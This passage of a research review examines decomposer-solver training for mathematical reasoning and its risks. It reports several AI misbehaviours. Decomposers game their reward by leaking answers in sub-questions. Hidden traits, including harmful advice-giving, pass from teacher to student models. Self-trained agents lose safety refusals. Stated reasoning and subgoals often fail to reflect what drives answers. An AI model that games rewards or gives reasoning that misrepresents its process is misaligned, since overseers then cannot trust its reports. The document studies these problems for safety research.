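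Methods that adjust the strength of their hints also have to keep up with a solver that is improving. Xia and colleagues reward their hint writer most when the solver succeeds about half the time, the same target as R-Zero's proposer. An update that makes the hints stronger may turn out to be a mistake once the solver improves. The harm is probably limited to a round of hints that give away too much, since the problem and its answer don't change. A²D avoids this by never updating its decomposer, but then its sub-questions don't adapt as the solver improves.

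A plateau seems unavoidable with a fixed set of problems. Once the solver reliably solves every problem it can solve with help, it fails every attempt at the rest, so no problem produces both successes and failures to learn from. Inventing new problems could postpone the plateau, but the loop would also need answers to them.

Accuracy on new problems can also fall even when all the training answers are correct, as it did late in SOAR's training on hard problems and in Qwen3-8B's training with several hints per failure. The likely causes are overfitting and dependence on hints, and loss of variety is another risk.

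Nobody has tested whether the decomposer and solver can keep improving each other over many rounds. Even SOAR, which has feedback in both directions, promoted its student at most four times. SAGE's runs ended at about the point where voting collapsed on DAPO, and reporting the best checkpoint would have hidden a late decline. R-Zero showed no obvious problems until round 4, so a convincing test would need to run for perhaps 15 rounds on a fixed set of problems and report results for the final checkpoint. A second run of the same length, with the decomposer fixed after the first round, would show whether continuing to train it helps the solver or gradually makes the sub-questions worse.

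## Inspection of the sub-questions and of the trained models' behaviour

Sub-questions can make a solver more accurate even when they give away the answer or make sense to no other solver. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to mathematics, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers can't detect either problem from accuracy scores, so they have to inspect the sub-questions and test the trained models in other ways.

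### Checking sub-problems against the rules of calculus

Most subjects have no exact definition of a good sub-problem, but differentiation comes close. To differentiate sin(x²), the chain rule needs the derivative of x², which is 2x, and the answer is 2x cos(x²). Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, use such rules to define three checks on a sub-problem:

- Easier: it has fewer nested functions than the original.
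- Helpful: its derivative appears in the original's derivative, either as a factor or as one term of a sum.
- Related: it follows from the original by the chain, product or sum rule.

Qasim and colleagues applied the checks to sub-problems that a language model had written in the style of LADDER. Of these, 21.6% failed at least one check; 5.8% were not easier, 11.3% were not helpful and 8.7% were not related. They say that sub-problems taken directly from the rules always pass.

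The 21.6% figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of sub-problems or name the model that wrote them. LADDER's variants are also meant as practice on similar problems, so a variant can be useful without being part of the original solution.

The checks as stated reject some of the method's own sub-problems. For example, applying the product rule to x sin x gives sin x as a sub-problem. This fails two of the three checks, because sin x has as many nested functions as x sin x, and its derivative, cos x, is only a factor within one term of the full derivative, sin x + x cos x. The claimed perfect pass rate can't be right for these definitions, and looser definitions might also change the 21.6%.

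Training on rule-based sub-problems raised Qwen3-1.5B's accuracy from 57.0% to 79.6% on 100 test problems. Accuracy reached 62.4% when sub-problems didn't have to be easier, 69.2% when they didn't have to be helpful, and 73.8% when they didn't have to be related. These results suggest that validity matters, but the 57.0% is the untrained model's score, so they don't show how ordinary training on other calculus problems would compare.

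Qasim and colleagues also estimate that LADDER's invalid sub-problems would cause a loss of 4.8 points. They multiplied the failure rate by the total gain to get this figure, and did not train a model on those sub-problems. The experiments cover only differentiation and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Competition mathematics has no comparable set of rules, but two checks can still be made by measurement. A sub-problem is easier if the solver solves it more often than it solves the original, and helpful if seeing its solution makes the solver better at the original. MagicBeanStalk already filters its sub-problems by the helpfulness measure. A²D's sub-questions about school clubs have no definite answers, so a success rate can't be measured for them.

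### Subgoals fitted to one solver

A measure based on one solver's success can favour sub-problems that only that solver can use. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* studies this with tasks such as finding a program that turns the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4. One solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The decomposer predicts the list after the next step, here 7, −1, 2, −2, −1, and the solver writes an operation to produce it.

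Training tasks come with a reference program, so each step has a reference subgoal. A decomposer that only imitates these subgoals can make a small mistake with large consequences. For example, the prediction 7, 0, 2, 3, −1 matches the reference in three of five places, but no available operation can produce it from the input. The researchers therefore added a reward that increases with the probability that the frozen solver writes the reference operation when given the predicted subgoal. The table shows percentages for Deepcoder, one of their sets of list tasks, averaged over five seeds.

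| Decomposer's training | Subgoal matches the reference | Solver writes the reference operation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.2 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Imitation and solver reward | 31.7 | 87.2 | 73.6 |

The reward made the subgoals more useful to the solver but much less like the reference subgoals. The worse decomposer would therefore have scored higher in an audit that only compared subgoals with the reference.

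But the reward alone was not enough. When the researchers removed imitation, agreement with the reference subgoals on the training tasks dropped to between 2% and 9% and never recovered. The solver's accuracy on those tasks kept rising, to about 59% on Deepcoder, yet the finished system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. The researchers conclude that the decomposer had drifted to degenerate subgoals that the solver could still work with on the training data.

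The test result comes from a single seed, and the paper gives no examples of the degenerate subgoals. The decomposer may have learned to repeat the task's final output. The solver had trained with access to that output but without a subgoal, so it could still have worked out many of the operations. This would resemble the loss of useful sub-questions in DAC-RL.

A²D and DAC-RL have no reference sub-questions to imitate. Their only explicit safeguards against this drift are format rules and, in DAC-RL, a minimum number of sub-questions. The starting model probably helps too, because it can already write sensible sub-questions, whereas the decomposers in the programming experiment were untrained at the start.

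### Sub-questions that give away the answer

A decomposer can also earn its reward by solving the problem itself and writing down the answer, as happened in A²D and DAC-RL when the reward was average accuracy. Giving the reward when at least one of several attempts succeeds weakens this incentive, partly because the decomposer's own answer may be wrong.

Suppose the decomposer and the solver would each solve a problem 20% of the time, and the solver copies any answer it is given. If the decomposer writes down an answer, all eight of the solver's attempts are right or wrong together, so the average reward is 0.2 whether the rule rewards average accuracy or at least one success in eight. If it writes sub-questions that leave the solver's success rate at 20%, the average reward is still 0.2 under the first rule but 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83, under the second.

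This protection disappears when the hint writer can see a reference solution, because any answer it gives away is then correct. *Teach to Learn* rewards a model for helpful hints drawn from reference solutions, so checking for leaks matters more there than in A²D. The reward used by Xia and colleagues includes a safeguard, since it falls to zero when every attempt succeeds.

The simplest test is to search the sub-questions for the stored answer, which would catch more leaks than A²D's search for stock phrases. But a short number such as 5 often appears in a sub-question by chance, so the result would need to be compared with the same search on an untrained decomposer's output. The search would also miss an answer written indirectly, such as "half of ten".

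A stronger test gives the sub-questions to a solver too weak to do the remaining work, or hides the original problem from the solver. If the solver still gets the right answer, the sub-questions almost certainly contain it. Wu and colleagues did something close to this by giving one trained decomposer's sub-questions to three solvers. Leaked answers should have helped the weakest solver most, but on grade-school problems that solver gained the least, so leakage probably doesn't explain the gains. A²D also gave its sub-questions to several solvers, but only as help during training.

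The other test is to remove the hints and measure accuracy. A²D, SAGE and POPE all report such results, so their gains can't come from reading an answer in the prompt. DAC-RL's main results are more open to this objection because the model writes and uses sub-questions at test time, so the score includes any solving done while writing them. Only the run that mixed DAC-RL with ordinary RL was tested with step-by-step reasoning instead.

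Good accuracy without hints doesn't prove that the training hints contained no answers. STaR, by design, showed the model the answer during training and still improved it on some tasks. But leaked answers may limit what a solver learns. Chen and colleagues conclude that abstract hints help a model explore, while concrete hints help it exploit what it can already do, and a final answer is about as concrete as a hint can be.

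### Traits that pass between models with the same start

A solver might also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

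1. Instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers.
3. Train another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from a copy that had no such instruction.

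The students often adopted the teacher's preference, and the effect was even stronger for some politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. A classifier could barely distinguish number sequences written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones.

The effect is uneven. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on those animals' numbers, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found the effect with chess moves, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it on seven more tasks.

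A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let both models start with the same weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

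$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory covers only a single step from the shared start and doesn't guarantee the same result over a whole training run. A shared start also isn't strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models when the training questions cover many topics.

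In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training shortcut that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank controls the size of these matrices. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared at rank 32 when they removed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that the student had seen in training.

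*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also finds the effect only under low-rank training. It attributes the transfer to the student learning a fixed shift in its internal activations that imitates the teacher's bias.

A trait's absence from one test doesn't prove that the trait is gone. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the starting model, trained on numbers the previous generation had produced. Owls appeared in every teacher's answers, in 55.6% of the first students' answers and in 21.1% of the tenth generation's. Without the usual system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted towards the teachers'. The rates may not be typical, because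 the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers.

Traits can pass from teacher to student even when the student writes all its own training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful advice, then had them score the words in students' answers to harmless prompts. The students became misaligned, more so than students that imitated the teachers' written answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found an effect on animal preferences after about 5,000 student answers. However, these teachers score every word, while a verifier gives one verdict on a whole solution and has no trait to pass on.

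Subliminal learning is more likely when two models start from the same model. The decomposer and solver also do so in decomposer-solver training, including SOAR and A²D's main run, which uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as does much of this research. In DAC-RL the two roles share their weights, so a trait learned in one role can affect the other directly.

A²D's solver doesn't train on the decomposer's words, but its imitation loss closely resembles the number experiment. In both, a model writes text with extra instructions in its prompt, and the same model then learns to write that text without them. If the sub-questions give the guided solutions some habit unrelated to mathematics, the solver could learn it. Transfer may be weaker than in the experiments, because A²D's decomposer has no deliberately planted trait and updating all the weights during training may prevent the effect.

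None of the decomposer-solver projects described here has tested whether the decomposer passes hidden traits to the solver. A simple test would be to give the decomposer a harmless preference, remove any mention of it from the sub-questions and guided solutions, train the solver as usual, and compare its preferences with those of a solver trained with an ordinary decomposer. Repeating the test with a solver from another model family would show whether transfer depends on both models starting from the same base model. If a trait did pass on, the method in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) might help. It reduced the transfer of a French-language style while keeping much of the gain on grade-school mathematics.

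### Safety before and after self-training

Some studies have measured whether self-improving systems become less safe. Wang and colleagues, who proposed information gain as an early warning of decline, cite two from 2026. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* found that an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment, its trained tendency to avoid harm. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* found that an agent's accumulated experiences could combine to weaken its safety limits.

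*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen and colleagues, separates systems that improve by changing their memory or tools while in use from those that change their weights in a training phase. A²D, DAC-RL and SAGE all change the weights. An operator can inspect or delete a stored memory, but can't easily remove one lesson from a model's weights.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured both kinds of change. For memory, they used a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B that summarised strategies from its past work and read those summaries before new tasks. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights did not change. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

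Models put through several kinds of self-training, including four trained with Absolute Zero, all became less safe than before on the tests of harmful requests. In two new runs of 200 updates, the share of safe responses gradually fell as training continued. The training tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and lost its earlier caution about phishing websites.

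These comparisons don't show that self-generated tasks caused the decline, because the same amount of training on human-written programming problems might have had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues would need to run that control to find out. Two of the four Absolute Zero models also started from base models with no training as assistants. Those base models may have seemed safe partly because they failed to follow instructions, in which case following instructions better would make them look less safe.

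A short round of safety training repaired only part of the damage. It raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Askin and colleagues had much more success with models they had deliberately misaligned. Training those models on good answers to almost any one type of task brought misalignment close to zero. Models that give harmful advice may need different repairs from models that stop refusing harmful requests.

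Absolute Zero is the closest of these cases to decomposer-solver training because it trains one model through practice on tasks with checked answers. The main results for A²D, DAC-RL and SAGE measure accuracy, which wouldn't reveal a similar loss of safety. Running the same refusal tests before training, after ordinary GRPO and after training with sub-questions would show whether the sub-questions affect refusal.

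### Whether readable sub-questions help people supervise a model

Decomposition might also make a model safer to use, since a person can check a short sub-question more easily than a long solution. This was the original purpose of iterated amplification. But the benefit depends on whether the solver uses the steps it writes.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered sub-questions within a single text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. To see whether the stated reasoning affected the final answer, they cut it short or inserted mistakes. They also tested whether biases planted in the prompt influenced the answer.

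Answering each sub-question in a separate context made the stated reasoning much more faithful, meaning closer to what determined the answer, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Faithfulness likely improved because a model answering an isolated sub-question can't steer its reply towards a conclusion it has already reached. The experiment used prompting, so it can't show whether this improvement would persist under training that rewards correct final answers.

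A²D and DAC-RL don't have this safeguard, because their solvers see the original problem and all the sub-questions at once. DecompRL comes closer because its implementer writes each function separately, but a listed function can still go unused.

Later research gives more reason for caution about stated reasoning. In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in prompts. When a model used a hint, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20%. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

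The programming experiment shows how a reward for the solver's success can make stated steps less faithful. With this reward, the solver wrote the reference operation in 87.2% of steps, but the decomposer had stated the reference subgoal in only 31.7%. So in at least 55.5% of steps, the solver wrote an operation whose output differed from the stated subgoal. Some of these differences may be as small as one number in a list. The figures for imitation alone don't imply any such mismatch. Someone reading the subgoals from the decomposer trained with the solver reward would often be misled about what the program did, even though those subgoals helped solve more tasks.

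DAC-RL's sub-questions are easier to read, but many of its solutions don't explicitly answer them all, so it's unclear how much the solver depends on them. One could test this directly by changing one intermediate answer in a finished solution and having the model continue from there. If the final answer changed to match, the model was using that step. If it stayed the same, the model may have corrected the mistake or ignored the step, and its reasoning after the change might show which. Testing before and after training would show whether rewarding final answers makes the stated steps a better or worse guide to how the model solves problems.
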